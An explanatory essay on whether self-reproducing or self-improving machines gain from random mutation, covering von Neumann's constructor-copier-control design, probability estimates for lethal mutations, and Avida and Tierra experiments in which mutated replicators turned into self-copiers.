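# Can self-reproducing or self-improving machines benefit from random variation?

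## Machines, descriptions, variation and selection

A self-reproducing machine builds other machines like itself, and a self-improving machine makes itself or its successor better at something. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1948), the mathematician John von Neumann outlined how a self-reproducing machine could work. He added that random alterations would act on it "lethally as a rule", though some would leave it able to reproduce with changed traits. Biologists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued ever since about whether such changes can benefit a machine.

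Why should blindly altering a line of a working program do any good? Most programmers would expect the program to crash. At a 1966 symposium in Philadelphia, the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger put a number on that expectation. He said that if programs are changed at random, by single letters or by whole blocks, the chance of even seeing what the changed program would compute is less than 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>, because "it just jams". The proceedings, *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*, edited by Moorhead and Kaplan (1967), also record the replies. The biologist C. H. Waddington said that a text made of meaningful blocks can absorb many misprints. Another participant, Barricelli, said that a series of changes can get somewhere without every step being meaningful. Schützenberger answered that what matters is whether there is a reasonable chance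 of finding a path, not whether one exists. That is a fair way to put the problem, but making progress on it requires some definitions.

### A program that copies itself and sorts a list

A self-reproducing program might have twelve lines. Lines 1 to 5 copy all twelve lines into an empty stretch of memory and start the copy running. Lines 6 to 11 sort a list of *n* numbers by bubble sort, which makes *n* passes along the list, swapping any two neighbours where the left number is larger than the right. Line 12 prints the result.

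This program is an *automaton*, a machine completely described by a list of its parts and the rules they follow. Von Neumann wanted such a list, with an operational definition of every part, and thought that about a dozen kinds of part would be enough for a machine that reproduces while floating in a reservoir of spare parts. For the twelve-line program, the parts are instructions and the reservoir is free memory.

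A machine's *description* is the stored instructions that guide its construction and are copied to its offspring. Von Neumann kept the machine and its description separate, so offspring don't inherit damage to the machine, such as a bent arm, but they do inherit errors in the description. The twelve-line program is a cruder design, a *self-copier*, in which the text that runs is also the text that it copies. Its offspring therefore inherit any change that leaves the copying lines working.

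A *mutation* is a random change of one element, in the machine or in its description. Some mutations of the example:

| Change to one line | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete "start the copy" | Copies pile up in memory and never run; the line of descent ends |
| "Swap if larger" becomes "swap if smaller" | The list comes out in descending order |
| "Swap if larger" becomes "swap if larger or equal" | Equal numbers trade places; the printed list is the same |
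| "Make *n* passes" becomes "make *n* − 1 passes" | The printed list is the same, and ten numbers take 81 comparisons where they took 90 |
| "Copy twelve lines" becomes "copy five lines" | The offspring copy themselves in less than half the time and cannot sort |

Which of these are good changes? That depends on the *fitness* measure, the score or reproductive rate on which selection acts. A *neutral change* leaves fitness as it was. If fitness means printing the right list, dropping the last pass is neutral. If speed counts too, it is an improvement. (The *n*th pass really is unnecessary, since each pass carries at least one more number to its final place.)

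In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) copied, deleted or swapped one statement or machine-level instruction at random in real sorting programs, then checked whether the result still compiled and passed all its tests. Between 21 and 30 percent of the variants did, across bubble sort, insertion sort, merge sort and quick sort. Weak tests could have missed some damage, so the researchers checked 35 of the bubble sort variants that had passed by hand, and all 35 still met the specification. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables without affecting the output, and six did some redundant work.

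For changes of this kind, Schützenberger's figure is wrong by about a thousand orders of magnitude. But part of his argument survives. Moving whole statements around keeps most variants grammatical, which random typing would not, and Schützenberger did say that nothing interesting could happen without some "built-in matching" between the text and what it controls. Also, surviving a change does not by itself improve a program, though some changes do. *Software is Not Fragile* tried all simple changes to code that actually runs and found that up to 89 percent of the variants that compiled ran without error, and that "a few" were improvements.

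*Selection* is any process that keeps or multiplies some variants and drops others according to how they perform. No one has to do the choosing. In Avida, the simulated world of self-copying programs used in *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), each new program goes into a cell, replacing a randomly chosen occupant once every cell is full. Programs that copy themselves faster end up in more of the cells. Because removal is random, chance also affects how many copies of each program survive, so a very small advantage may make no difference. *Selective pressures on genomes in molecular evolution*, another Avida study, therefore calls a mutation neutral if it changes fitness by less than 1/*N*, where *N* is the population size, 3,600 in its experiments.

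Without self-reproduction, somebody has to design the selection by hand, as *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) points out. Turing (1950) described such an arrangement when he proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it. Changes to the child machine would serve as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection.

The two arrangements can have opposite effects on the same mutant. An experimenter who grades the sorted lists will throw out the "copy five lines" mutant. In a crowded memory where nobody grades the output, that mutant takes over because it copies itself faster without the sorting lines. Useful work persists in such a population only if it speeds up reproduction. Avida can let programs replicate faster if they evolve code for logical operations on numbers from their environment.

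### Blind to usefulness

*Random variation* is change made without regard to whether it will help. The everyday sense of "random" is stricter: Stephen Jay Gould, quoted in Wagner (2012), described it as "without order, predictability or pattern". A mutation can have plenty of order and still be random in the sense that matters for selection.

Random variation can have a cause. Darwin, in *Laws of Variation*, a chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), called it "a wholly incorrect expression" to say that variations were due to chance, and used the phrase only to admit ignorance of their causes. Nor do all mutations have to be equally likely. Merlin (2010), in *Evolutionary Chance Mutation*, recalls that biologists have long known of sites in the genome at least ten times more mutable than others, and of agents such as ultraviolet light that mutate particular sequences more often. A memory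 chip with a worn cell might garble line 9 of the sorting program far more often than line 3. Its errors are still random, because the cell's wear had nothing to do with whether changes to line 9 are useful. The output of a computer's pseudo-random number generator is also random enough for this purpose, even though its starting value determines it completely.

*Directed variation* is change proposed by a process that uses knowledge of what is likely to help. For example, a programmer might watch the sorting program run, see that the last pass never swaps anything, and delete that pass. Turing expected his method to beat evolution partly because the experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations" and, after tracing the cause of a weakness, can probably think of a change that would cure it.

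The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the distinction a formal test, which Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, adopts. Let *u* be the probability of mutating from version *A* to version *a*, *v* the probability of mutating back, and *w* the fitness. The mutation is directed if

*u* > *v*, and *u* > *v* because *w*(*a*) > *w*(*A*).

Suppose that the slip from *n* passes to *n* − 1 happens twice as often as the reverse slip. This variation is directed only if the difference exists because fewer passes save time. Kronfeldner adds that directedness comes in degrees. At the extreme, a process would produce only improvements, and selection would be unnecessary.

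Merlin is stricter, and calls a mutation directed only if it is more likely where it helps than where it doesn't and, where it helps, is also clearly more likely than harmful or neutral mutations. One of her cases shows why the second condition matters. When bacteria with a broken gene for making the nutrient leucine are starved of leucine, they mutate faster in just the region that holds the broken gene. Starvation switches that region on, which exposes its DNA to damage. Merlin thinks the extra mutations are probably a by-product of this, not a targeted repair, so she counts them as chance.

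Kronfeldner's and Merlin's tests can disagree about machines. A program might find its own slowest lines and mutate those more often, but otherwise blindly. Its variation is slightly directed by Kronfeldner's standard, because the program uses a little knowledge of where changes are likely to help, but it still counts as chance by Merlin's as long as most of the changes do harm. Treating directedness as a matter of degree seems more useful for engineering, where many methods are neither fully blind nor fully directed.

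Experimenters can also test whether mutation is blind. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew bacteria and then exposed them to a virus. If contact with the virus had caused resistance, similar cultures should have held similar numbers of resistant cells. If resistance arose by accident during growth, an early accident would leave many resistant cells in one culture, and a late one would leave only a few in another. The spread of the counts matched what accidents before the exposure would produce. Disputes continue, often because people use the wrong sense of "random". When a *Nature* article argued from the plant *Arabidopsis* that mutation is not random, opponents of evolutionary theory announced that the theory had lost its foundations. *Is mutation nonrandom?* (2022), a response, examines in what sense the theory needs mutation to be random.

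### Reproducing without improving, and the reverse

A self-reproducing machine makes another machine like itself. A self-improving machine makes itself, or a successor, better by some measure. A *successor* is any machine that another machine has built or designed to follow it, whether or not it resembles its maker. People often confuse self-reproduction with self-improvement, probably because living things do both.

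Machines can easily reproduce without improving. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann considered self-replication alone trivial because crystals replicate without ever growing more complex. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) notes that if the experimenter sets Avida's mutation rate to zero, a program can in principle copy itself perfectly every time. Under those conditions, the twelve-line sorter would still make the unnecessary pass after a million generations.

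A machine can also improve without reproducing. Turing's child machine, for example, improves through teaching. The sorter could improve itself in a small way by timing itself with *n* passes and with *n* − 1, checking that the two output lists match, and keeping the faster setting.

*Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) describes "proto-replicators", Avida programs whose code makes them always produce offspring that differ from themselves in the same way. This difference isn't a copying error, and it isn't necessarily an improvement. By contrast, a program that writes a much better sorter that contains no copying code has improved on itself without reproducing.

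*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies von Neumann's argument to self-improving AI. According to the paper, a self-reproducing automaton can turn random noise into useful mutation, whereas an automaton that cannot reproduce can degenerate under noise. This contrast holds for a machine left alone, but fails when something outside the machine keeps a good copy and throws away the bad ones. The programs in the experiments by Schulte and colleagues did not reproduce themselves, yet some of their random variants were useful.

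### Three meanings of "benefit"

Random variation does not benefit machines on average, if "benefit" means that the changed machine works better. For example, if a bubble sort program scores 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing them, the original scores 1, while the randomly changed copies that Schulte and colleagues made from its source code average about 0.27. It would therefore be unwise to accept a single random change to a program one depends on if the change could not be undone.

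A second meaning is that the line of descendants improves over time. This can be true while the first is false, because selection removes the failures and the descendants of a rare success start from the better version. If one in a thousand mutations of the sorter removes the unnecessary pass and the other 999 do harm or nothing, the line can still become faster, given enough tries and copying accurate enough to preserve the gain.

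The third meaning concerns a designer, who may find a better successor sooner by trying random changes than by other methods. Schulte and colleagues provide suggestive evidence for this. They planted a bug in each of 11 programs, held back the test that would expose it, and generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program. For 8 of the 11 programs, at least one variant passed the withheld test, so a random change had repaired the bug even though the variants were not chosen for doing so. But a designer without that test would not know which variant to keep. Schulte and colleagues propose using the variants in a way similar to an existing technique, which runs several versions of a program on the same input and treats disagreement as a possible sign of a fault.

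Whether blind edits bring an improvement sooner also depends on what else the designer could do. For the unnecessary pass, reading the code for a minute is better than making a thousand blind edits. For a bug that nobody suspects, the designer has no knowledge to direct the search, so blind edits that take a fraction of a second each may be worthwhile. A designer who leaves selection to reproduction alone can also lose out while the lineage does well. For example, the "copy five lines" mutant reproduces very successfully but no longer sorts.

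## Von Neumann's argument for machines that can build better machines

Von Neumann gave his fullest account of the argument in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois, in December 1949. He came back to it in a manuscript he started in late 1952 and dropped about a year later. After his death Arthur Burks, a philosopher and computer designer, edited both texts and published them as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The recording of the lectures was poor and the typescript had gaps, so Burks filled in parts of the text from listeners' notes, and the wording of the lecture is partly Burks's.

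### Two opposed intuitions

Von Neumann began with two statements that each seem obvious but contradict each other. The first is that a machine is more complicated than the things it makes, as machine tools in factories are. There is a reason to expect this of all machines. An automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it, along with rules for carrying out the work, so the builder seems to contain everything in the product and more. If that is right, then in a chain of machines that each build the next, every machine must be simpler than the one that built it, a tendency von Neumann called "degenerative".

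The second statement comes from observing living things, which make others as elaborate as themselves and whose descendants have become far more elaborate over time. Life began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings, and von Neumann found it inconceivable that they held any description of the organisms that came later. He considered that a gene might need to carry only a few cues because it acts inside an organism that already exists, but this doesn't explain how life developed from those first entities.

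Von Neumann did not think anyone understood organisms well enough to settle the question by studying them, so he turned to automata that he could specify completely. A single automaton that could make something as complicated as itself would disprove the general rule, suggested by factories, that machines can only make things simpler than themselves.

### Complication and the critical size

Von Neumann used "complication" to mean "the potentiality to do things". A scrap heap with a million parts, in an arrangement that would take volumes to describe, has no complication in this sense because it does nothing. He called the concept vague and unscientific, and expected a proper definition only after people had worked through some critical examples. He said that physicists had similarly discussed simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the concepts of energy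 and entropy.

Von Neumann provisionally used the number of parts as a crude measure of an automaton's complexity. He proposed a critical size below which automata can build only simpler automata, and above which they can build their equals or superiors. Above that size, with the right arrangement, the process can become "explosive", with each machine building another with greater potential than itself. For automata made from one or two dozen simple kinds of part, he guessed that the minimum number of parts was "in the millions", though he admitted he had no good estimate.

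His argument establishes less than this, because it presents only one large automaton that escapes degeneration. Other large automata may not escape it. For example, a machine tool with a million parts but no way to copy its instructions will still make only simpler things, such as bolts. Some small automata may also escape degeneration, since he did not prove that every small design degenerates.

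Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, rename the critical size a "complexity threshold" and suggest measuring it by the shortest description of a self-reproducing automaton. This would make the idea precise once someone had fixed the list of parts. But it would locate the smallest machine that can make its equal, and that machine might be unable to make anything else. The size at which machines can start to build their superiors could be quite different. (Experiments with small self-copying programs, in the next section, bear on both.)

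*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, cites a 1955 estimate of about 200,000 cells for the machine in von Neumann's manuscript, including its description. That machine exists in a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that each hold one of 29 states and change by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. The estimate is for one design that nobody had tried to make small. It can't be compared directly with the lecture's millions, which count parts such as girders and muscles.

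### Constructor, copier and control

The machine in the lecture floats in a reservoir of spare parts. Burks pieced together a parts list from the notes and memories of people who heard three earlier talks in June 1948. Four kinds of part produce, pass on or combine signals. The others are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when stimulated, an organ that fuses two parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. When a part drifts into the machine, the machine runs tests to identify it. For example, it can tell a signal organ from a girder because only the signal organ passes on a signal.

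Girders also serve for writing. A long chain of them can carry a message in binary, with a side piece at a joint for 1 and no side piece for 0. The message lists the steps for building some automaton X, and von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes X. He then specified three automata:

- **A**, the constructor, follows any chain φ(X) and builds X from the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes.
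- **B**, the copier, takes any chain and turns out two chains like it, without interpreting what they say.
- **C**, the control, switches A and B on at the right times and joins or separates the results.

A is a universal constructor because it can build any automaton made of the listed parts. Von Neumann warned that neither A nor B yet overcomes degeneration. A can build X only if it is given φ(X), which by any reasonable measure is as complicated as X. B only copies a chain, and two copies of a text are no more advanced than one.

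Under the direction of C, B first makes two copies of φ(X). A then builds X from one of them, and C ties the other copy to X and cuts the pair loose. Since X can be any automaton, it can be A + B + C:

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| B copies the description | (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
| A builds from one copy | (A + B + C) + (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |
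| C joins and releases | (A + B + C), and separately (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) |

The machine has reproduced, but the parent has used up its description and cannot reproduce again. Burks noted that having B make three copies fixes this. The change makes little difference to the logic of reproduction, but it matters a lot for selection. With two copies, the line never has more than one fertile machine at a time. With three, the number of fertile machines doubles each round, so a population of variants can form. In the 1948 paper and the manuscript, the parent keeps its description.

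### Why there is no circle

It can look as if the machine must contain a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end. The manuscript puts the difficulty in numbers. Suppose that the machine fits into a rectangle of α by β cells. Its description gives a state for every cell and six more numbers for position and size, with commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end. That comes to αβ + 6 numbers, αβ + 5 commas and one full stop, so the description takes up at least

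(αβ + 6) + (αβ + 5) + 1 = 2αβ + 12 cells.

A machine of 10 by 10 cells has 100 cells, but its description would need at least 212. No machine can contain its own description in this form.

Von Neumann avoided this problem by having the chain φ(A + B + C) describe only A, B and C, not itself. B copies the chain for the offspring, and B stays the same size however long the chain is. He called copying "the decisive step" for this reason. The definitions aren't circular either, because he specified A, B and C to work for any X before choosing A + B + C as the X.

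So the machine uses its description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that living cells use DNA in the same two ways when they translate genes into proteins and duplicate DNA, and that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Von Neumann gave several reasons against having a machine reproduce by examining itself and building what it finds. A machine's parts connect in all directions, which makes it harder to copy than a chain, whose parts form a line. Probing a working machine might also activate some of its parts and change it during the inspection. He also suspected that a machine that worked out its own description would run into logical paradoxes, but he gave no proof. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, treat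 self-examination as a second workable method, in which a machine might scan itself line by line and print a copy as it goes. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026), by contrast, reports an argument that accurate reproduction of complex things requires a separate description unless the laws of physics already contain the design.

A machine that reproduces by scanning itself copies all its damage and wear into its offspring, while a machine that builds its offspring from a separate description does not.

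### Adding a part

Now let X be A + B + C + D, where D is any automaton at all. (Readers who go to the originals should know that the 1948 paper and the manuscript use D for the sum A + B + C and call the added part F. Here D is the added part, as in the lecture.) The machine

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D)

will produce

(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D).

The parent lacks D, but its offspring and all later generations have it. If someone rebuilt the twelve-line sorting program this way, with its text stored separately from the code that runs, the copying machinery would be A + B + C and the sorting would be D.

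A machine has now built something more complicated than itself if we leave the chains out of the comparison, but if we count them, the parent already carried the plan for D. *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* explains that a fixed constructor can make something larger and more complex than itself because the extra complexity comes in with the instructions. This partly reconciles the two intuitions. The factory intuition is right that the builder needs a complete description of the product, but wrong that the builder itself must grow along with the description.

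Growth requires a longer or better description, but A, B and C cannot write one. A builds whatever the description specifies, and B copies the description. The machine will therefore keep making the same offspring unless something alters the description φ. The only source of change that von Neumann discussed in the lecture was chance.

### Where a random change lands

Von Neumann defined a mutation as a random change of one element anywhere in the system, and classified mutations by where they occur. The first three rows below are his categories, and the last is one he left implicit.

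| Element that changes | Effect on the machine | Effect on its offspring | Inherited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A, B or C itself | It usually cannot reproduce completely; C may fail to start A and B at the right time, for instance | Usually no working offspring | No |
| In the part of φ that describes A, B or C | None | A faulty A, B or C makes them sterile | No, because the line ends |
| In the part of φ that describes D | None | They have D′ in place of D, and carry the description of D′ | Yes |
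| In D itself | It has an altered D | They have the original D, which A builds from the intact description | No |

The last row assumes that the damaged D doesn't interfere with A, B or C. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, uses the contrast between the last two rows to define code and machine. A region of a self-reproducing object is code if changes there reappear in the offspring, and machine if they don't. By that test, D is part of the machine, and only the description of D is code.

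The table also assumes that the description changes before B copies it. An error during copying may affect only one of the two chains. If A builds from the faulty chain, the child has D′ but carries the unchanged description, and the change vanishes after one generation. If C ties the faulty chain to the child, the child is normal and D′ first appears in the grandchildren.

Von Neumann concluded that a random mutation is "most probably lethal", though it may be harmless to reproduction and inheritable. He gave no calculation. His classification does imply one, if every element is equally likely to change and the description has a fixed number of elements for each part. Let A + B + C have *a* parts and D have *d* parts, and let the description use *k* elements per part. The whole system then has (1 + *k*)(*a* + *d*) elements, of which (1 + *k*)*a* either belong to A + B + C or describe it.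 So

P(lethal or sterilizing) = *a* / (*a* + *d*)

P(inherited change in D) = [*k* / (1 + *k*)] × *d* / (*a* + *d*).

With 900 parts in A + B + C, 100 parts in D and two description elements per part, 90 percent of mutations end the line and about 7 percent are inheritable. The remaining 3 percent or so change D for only one lifetime. If A + B + C has 100 parts and D has 900, only 10 percent of mutations end the line and 60 percent are inheritable. Mutations are therefore "most probably lethal" only in a machine that consists mostly of reproductive equipment.

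The calculation assumes that every change to A, B or C, or to their description, is fatal. Von Neumann said in the lecture only that a machine with such a change will "usually" not reproduce completely, and wrote in the manuscript that its offspring are "presumably" sterile. Experimenters later tested how often such changes are fatal.

A mutation is non-lethal if the machine can still reproduce. If D sorts lists and D′ prints gibberish, the change from D to D′ is still a non-lethal, inheritable mutation. The classification shows where a useful change could occur and be passed on, but not how often a change there would be useful.

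### Question (E)

The manuscript opens with five questions. Turing had already answered question (A), which automata can carry out every logical operation. Von Neumann promised affirmative answers to the next three: whether one automaton can build another (B), whether one can build all the others (C) and whether one can build itself (D). Question (E), about evolution, is whether automata that build automata can progress from simpler types to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient ones.

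He promised much less on (E), because the question needed a clearer formulation, "particularly of the meaning of 'efficiency'". The definition matters because, as with the sorting program, what counts as progress depends on the measure. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann was interested in self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get automata that could solve hard scientific and engineering problems. A measure suited to that purpose would have to include the work that D does, which reproduction alone does not measure.

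The manuscript's short section on evolution (1.8) makes two suggestions. One is to build devices into the automaton that rewrite its description in response to stimuli it has received, so that its experience changes what its offspring inherit. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in building such devices, and called them a step in the right direction that would need a lot more analysis. Such a device would supply directed variation only if it had information about which changes help, and he didn't say where that information would come from.

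The other suggestion is that conflict between automata could lead to natural selection. Machines in the cellular model cannot easily move, so they conflict when two of them would use the same place. But von Neumann had designed his machine to avoid this. Each machine builds its offspring at a fixed distance (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>) from itself. Generations *p* and *q* are therefore (*q* − *p*) times that distance apart, and a large enough *y*<sub>1</sub> keeps them from overlapping. A machine that builds one offspring after another has to keep changing the distance, by a rule that stops any two of its descendants from colliding.

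On an unlimited grid, a family that follows these rules never runs out of room. A variant that reproduces faster will come to outnumber a slower one but never displace it. Competition would begin only where separate families grew into each other, and von Neumann expected "unforeseeable malfunctions" there. He said the conditions under which conflict could drive evolution might be complicated and deserved study.

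Von Neumann gave no mutation rate or model of selection for either suggestion. As Sayama and Nehaniv observe, his cellular machine has no source of variation. Every cell obeys a fixed rule, and a mutation happens only if someone changes a cell from outside. Burks thought that a complete answer to (E) would amount to a probabilistic model of self-reproduction and evolution, which von Neumann did not live to produce. (He did calculate how to get reliable results from unreliable parts, which comes up later in connection with copying errors.) *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) concludes that he gave his system the potential to become more complex but did not ask what would drive it to do so, and that he ignored interactions between machines as a possible drive. The criticism about interactions is slightly unfair, given his remark about conflict, but he took that idea no further than one paragraph.

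### A connected family of machines

Barry McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000), argues that von Neumann's main result was an infinite family of self-reproducing machines connected by mutations, rather than a single machine that copies itself. If A, B and C stay fixed, every choice of D gives another self-reproducing machine, and D can be as complicated as one likes. The descriptions of any two members differ only in the part that covers D, and a mutation in that part turns one member into another. A path of such mutations therefore leads from the simplest members to members of any complexity, and every machine along it can reproduce.

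This reading helps with an old dispute about what makes self-reproduction nontrivial. Burks emphasized that von Neumann's machine was a universal constructor and could also be a universal computer. Gabor Herman replied in 1973 that a machine could meet such a universality requirement and still reproduce trivially. In 1984 Christopher Langton, who founded the field of artificial life, dropped universality and required only that the machine both carry out its instructions and copy them. Sayama and Nehaniv object that Langton's own self-copying loops meet this requirement but cannot pass on any variation.

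In the lecture, von Neumann wanted to exclude growing crystals, and suggested doing so by requiring a self-reproducing machine to be capable of inheritable mutation. If he wanted machines to grow in complexity, then universality matters for a different reason from Burks's. A constructor that can build only a few kinds of thing belongs to a family of machines that can't grow past a certain complexity.

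The family is not obviously connected. In the manuscript's code the digits give the states of cells, so changing a digit in the description of D usually gives another machine that A can build. But changing a comma may garble everything after it, and changing a digit never makes the description longer. To enlarge the machine, a mutation would have to change the stated size of the rectangle and insert a matching row of numbers at once. One-element changes, which are all that von Neumann's definition covers, therefore link machines that fit in the same rectangle. They lead to bigger machines only if the rectangle already has blank space, or if errors can also insert or duplicate stretches of the description. Also, D can be any automaton, including one that destroys C, so the paths have to avoid some members that don't reproduce. These gaps look repairable, and McMullin's claim is plausible once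 they are repaired.

Even so, a path is only a possibility, and Schützenberger's question about the chance of finding one applies here with full force. Suppose that the description of D has 1,000 binary marks and that a better D differs from the present one in 20 of them. Single changes can make those 20 corrections in any order, which gives 20! or about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> shortest paths, all of them open. The probability that 20 random changes in a row will follow one of these paths is

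20! / 1000<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>−42</sup>.

The chance is far higher if something preserves partial progress. That depends on whether the intermediate machines do better than their rivals, which we can't infer from the fact that the machines are connected.

Any series of single changes that leads from a blank D to an elaborate one can also run in reverse, and the machines can reproduce at every step. Like the "copy five lines" mutant, a machine that loses D altogether can still reproduce, and has less to build.

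## What happened when self-reproducing programs were mutated

Von Neumann never saw his self-reproducing machine run. Programmers have since written programs based on his design, altered them and followed their descendants. The results bear on three of his claims: that a change to the description of the constructor makes the machine's offspring sterile, that a line of such machines can inherit improvements, and that a machine needs parts "in the millions" before it can build its equal.

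Much of this work uses Avida or the older Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Tom Ray in which small programs share one computer memory. The programs in both systems are usually self-copiers, so researchers who wanted to test von Neumann's claims had to write new ones that carry a separate description.

### A changed decoding rule can breed true

The constructor A needs a rule for turning a description into a machine. In a program, the rule can be a table that gives one instruction for each symbol. The table is part of A, so the description must also describe the table, and a mutation in that part of the description gives the child a different table. Von Neumann expected such a child to be sterile. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp (2001), in *Who Needs Genomes?*, agreed that these children would typically be sterile, but thought that some would produce offspring like themselves, with the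 same new table.

Changing the rule could matter for evolution. With a fixed rule, one mutation can turn a given machine into only a fixed set of others, and if all of those are worse, the line stops improving. If the rule changes, the same errors in the description produce different machines, some of which might be better.

A new table does not always garble the offspring. Suppose that the table's entry for the symbol S changes from one instruction to another. The child with the new table still works, because its parent built it with the old one. The change takes effect when the child reads its description to build offspring. If S also occurs elsewhere in the description, it now yields the wrong instruction there; otherwise, the offspring come out right, new table included. Hasegawa and McMullin (2013), in *Analysing the Mutational Pathways of a von Neumann Self-reproducer*, call a new rule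 that can still handle the inherited description "backward compatible".

McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp tested the idea by starting Tierra with a program that decoded its description through a table. Programs with changed tables appeared and passed the changes on to their offspring. To check that the decoding rule had changed, the researchers put a remote descendant's description into the original program, which could not rebuild the descendant from it. They didn't expect these changes to open new evolutionary paths, because the code only swapped one symbol for another.

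Ordinary Tierra programs can't change their decoding rule at all. Taylor (1999), in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, worked out which of von Neumann's parts such a program contains. The processor that interprets the instructions and the system that schedules them belong to the world, so A and C lie outside the program. Its text amounts to φ(B + D), and no mutation of that text can reach the decoding rule. On this reading, a self-copier is a von Neumann machine with most of its constructor built into its surroundings. (McMullin had classed such programs as reproducing by self-inspection.)

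The fullest count of what mutations do to a constructor comes from a program that Tomonori Hasegawa and McMullin wrote for Avida, which Hasegawa (2015) describes in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*. The program has 644 words, each a number that the processor can run as one of 28 instructions. The first 322 words are the machine and the other 322 are its description. Of the machine's words, 294 carry out the steps of reproduction and 28 form the decoding table. To reproduce, the machine translates the description word by word into the first half of the child, then copies the description unchanged into the second half. It has no D, because every part of it serves reproduction.

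Each of the 322 words in the description can change to any of 27 others, which gives 8,694 possible single mutations. Hasegawa tested all of them and counted a mutant as viable if it or a descendant would multiply exponentially. Every mutation alters the description of A, B or C, so under von Neumann's classification every mutant should be a dead end.

| Part of the machine that the mutation alters | Mutants | Viable | Share viable |
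|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for decoding | 756 | 45 | 6% |
| Decoding loop | 4,482 | 222 | 5% |
| Preparation for copying | 1,404 | 322 | 23% |
| Copying loop | 1,296 | 101 | 8% |
| Decoding table | 756 | 189 | 25% |
| All | 8,694 | 879 | 10% |

Another 7,787 mutants were not viable, and 28 produced too many different programs for Hasegawa to classify. Von Neumann was therefore right about nine in ten of the mutations. Two rewritten versions that did not use Avida's built-in copying instruction also had about 10 percent viable mutants, so the figure may be typical of this design, but it is weak evidence about other languages.

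The decoding table results exactly match the argument about the symbol S. The working part of the machine never uses seven of the 28 instructions. Each of those seven table entries can change in 27 ways, which accounts for all 189 viable table mutants (7 × 27). All 567 changes that removed an instruction the machine uses were fatal.

A new decoding rule can be passed on unchanged to offspring, but these new rules are poorer than the old one because the table has lost one instruction and lists another twice. Baugh and McMullin (2013), in *Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype mapping in a von Neumann Self-reproduction*, followed this process in Tierra for about 250,000 generations. Their program's table listed 64 instructions, of which the machine used 28. All 36 unused instructions eventually dropped out. Once an instruction has left the table, no description can specify it, so the losses accumulate.

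Baugh and McMullin suggest that a table in which several symbols stand for the same common instruction could be beneficial, because an error that turns one of these symbols into another does no harm. They had not yet tested whether selection favours such tables. The drawback is clearer, since a constructor that can no longer write 36 of the 64 instructions in its world is no longer universal, and its descendants can become fewer kinds of machine.

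### Faster reproducers without a constructor

The same Avida program did badly on the second claim, von Neumann's idea that a machine could improve by keeping A, B and C while D changed. Hasegawa ran 30 populations for 50,000 updates each (an update is Avida's unit of time), with enough copying errors that about 11 percent of births had at least one wrong word. The original program stayed the most common in 20 populations. A mutant with a changed description overtook it in six, and a mutant with an altered machine but the old description overtook it in the other four.

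Hasegawa traced one of the six takeovers instruction by instruction. An error had changed a number in the description from 13, which the table translates as "save this value", to 14, which it translates as "subtract one". The first program to carry the error still had a normal machine, and its offspring were the first to run the altered instruction. Von Neumann's scheme predicts this one-generation delay for an error in the copied description.

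Without the saved value, the decoding loop ran twice instead of 322 times. It wrote the child's first word correctly and the second wrongly. The copying loop then happened to start at the second word, so it overwrote the mistake and copied all the remaining words of the parent, both machine and description. One changed word had turned a von Neumann machine into a self-copier that still carried the old description but no longer decoded it.

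The self-copier took 22,172 steps to reproduce, and the original took 52,218. When Hasegawa started one of each in an empty world with no errors, the self-copier displaced the original before update 40,000. The mutants in the other five takeovers reproduced in almost the same number of steps and copied almost the same number of words, so they were probably self-copiers too.

McMullin and Hasegawa (2012), in *Von Neumann Redux*, had expected that mutations could lead to self-copying, but were surprised that it took only one, since several steps of reproduction have to fit together. They consider the change practically irreversible, because a self-copier avoids the work of decoding and suffers no disadvantage as a result. Hasegawa estimates that at most 58 of the 8,694 mutations have this effect, but one is enough to introduce self-copying into a population.

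Measured by reproductive rate, this self-copier is clearly a large inherited improvement. Of the 8,694 mutants, 75 multiplied faster than the original, and 57 of those were between two and three times as fast, the range this self-copier falls in. Most of the single mutations that helped probably did so by breaking the decoding. The line could still evolve afterwards, as self-copiers do in nearly all Avida research, but it had lost the separation between machine and description, and with it a decoding rule that could itself evolve.

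Von Neumann's architecture had drawbacks in Avida and almost none of its advantages, which limits how far this result counts against it. He wanted a separate description because a working machine is hard to inspect and may change while something probes it. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp point out that neither problem arises in computer memory, where a program can read any location without disturbing it. Copying is also unusually easy in Avida, where the standard self-copier has only 15 instructions.

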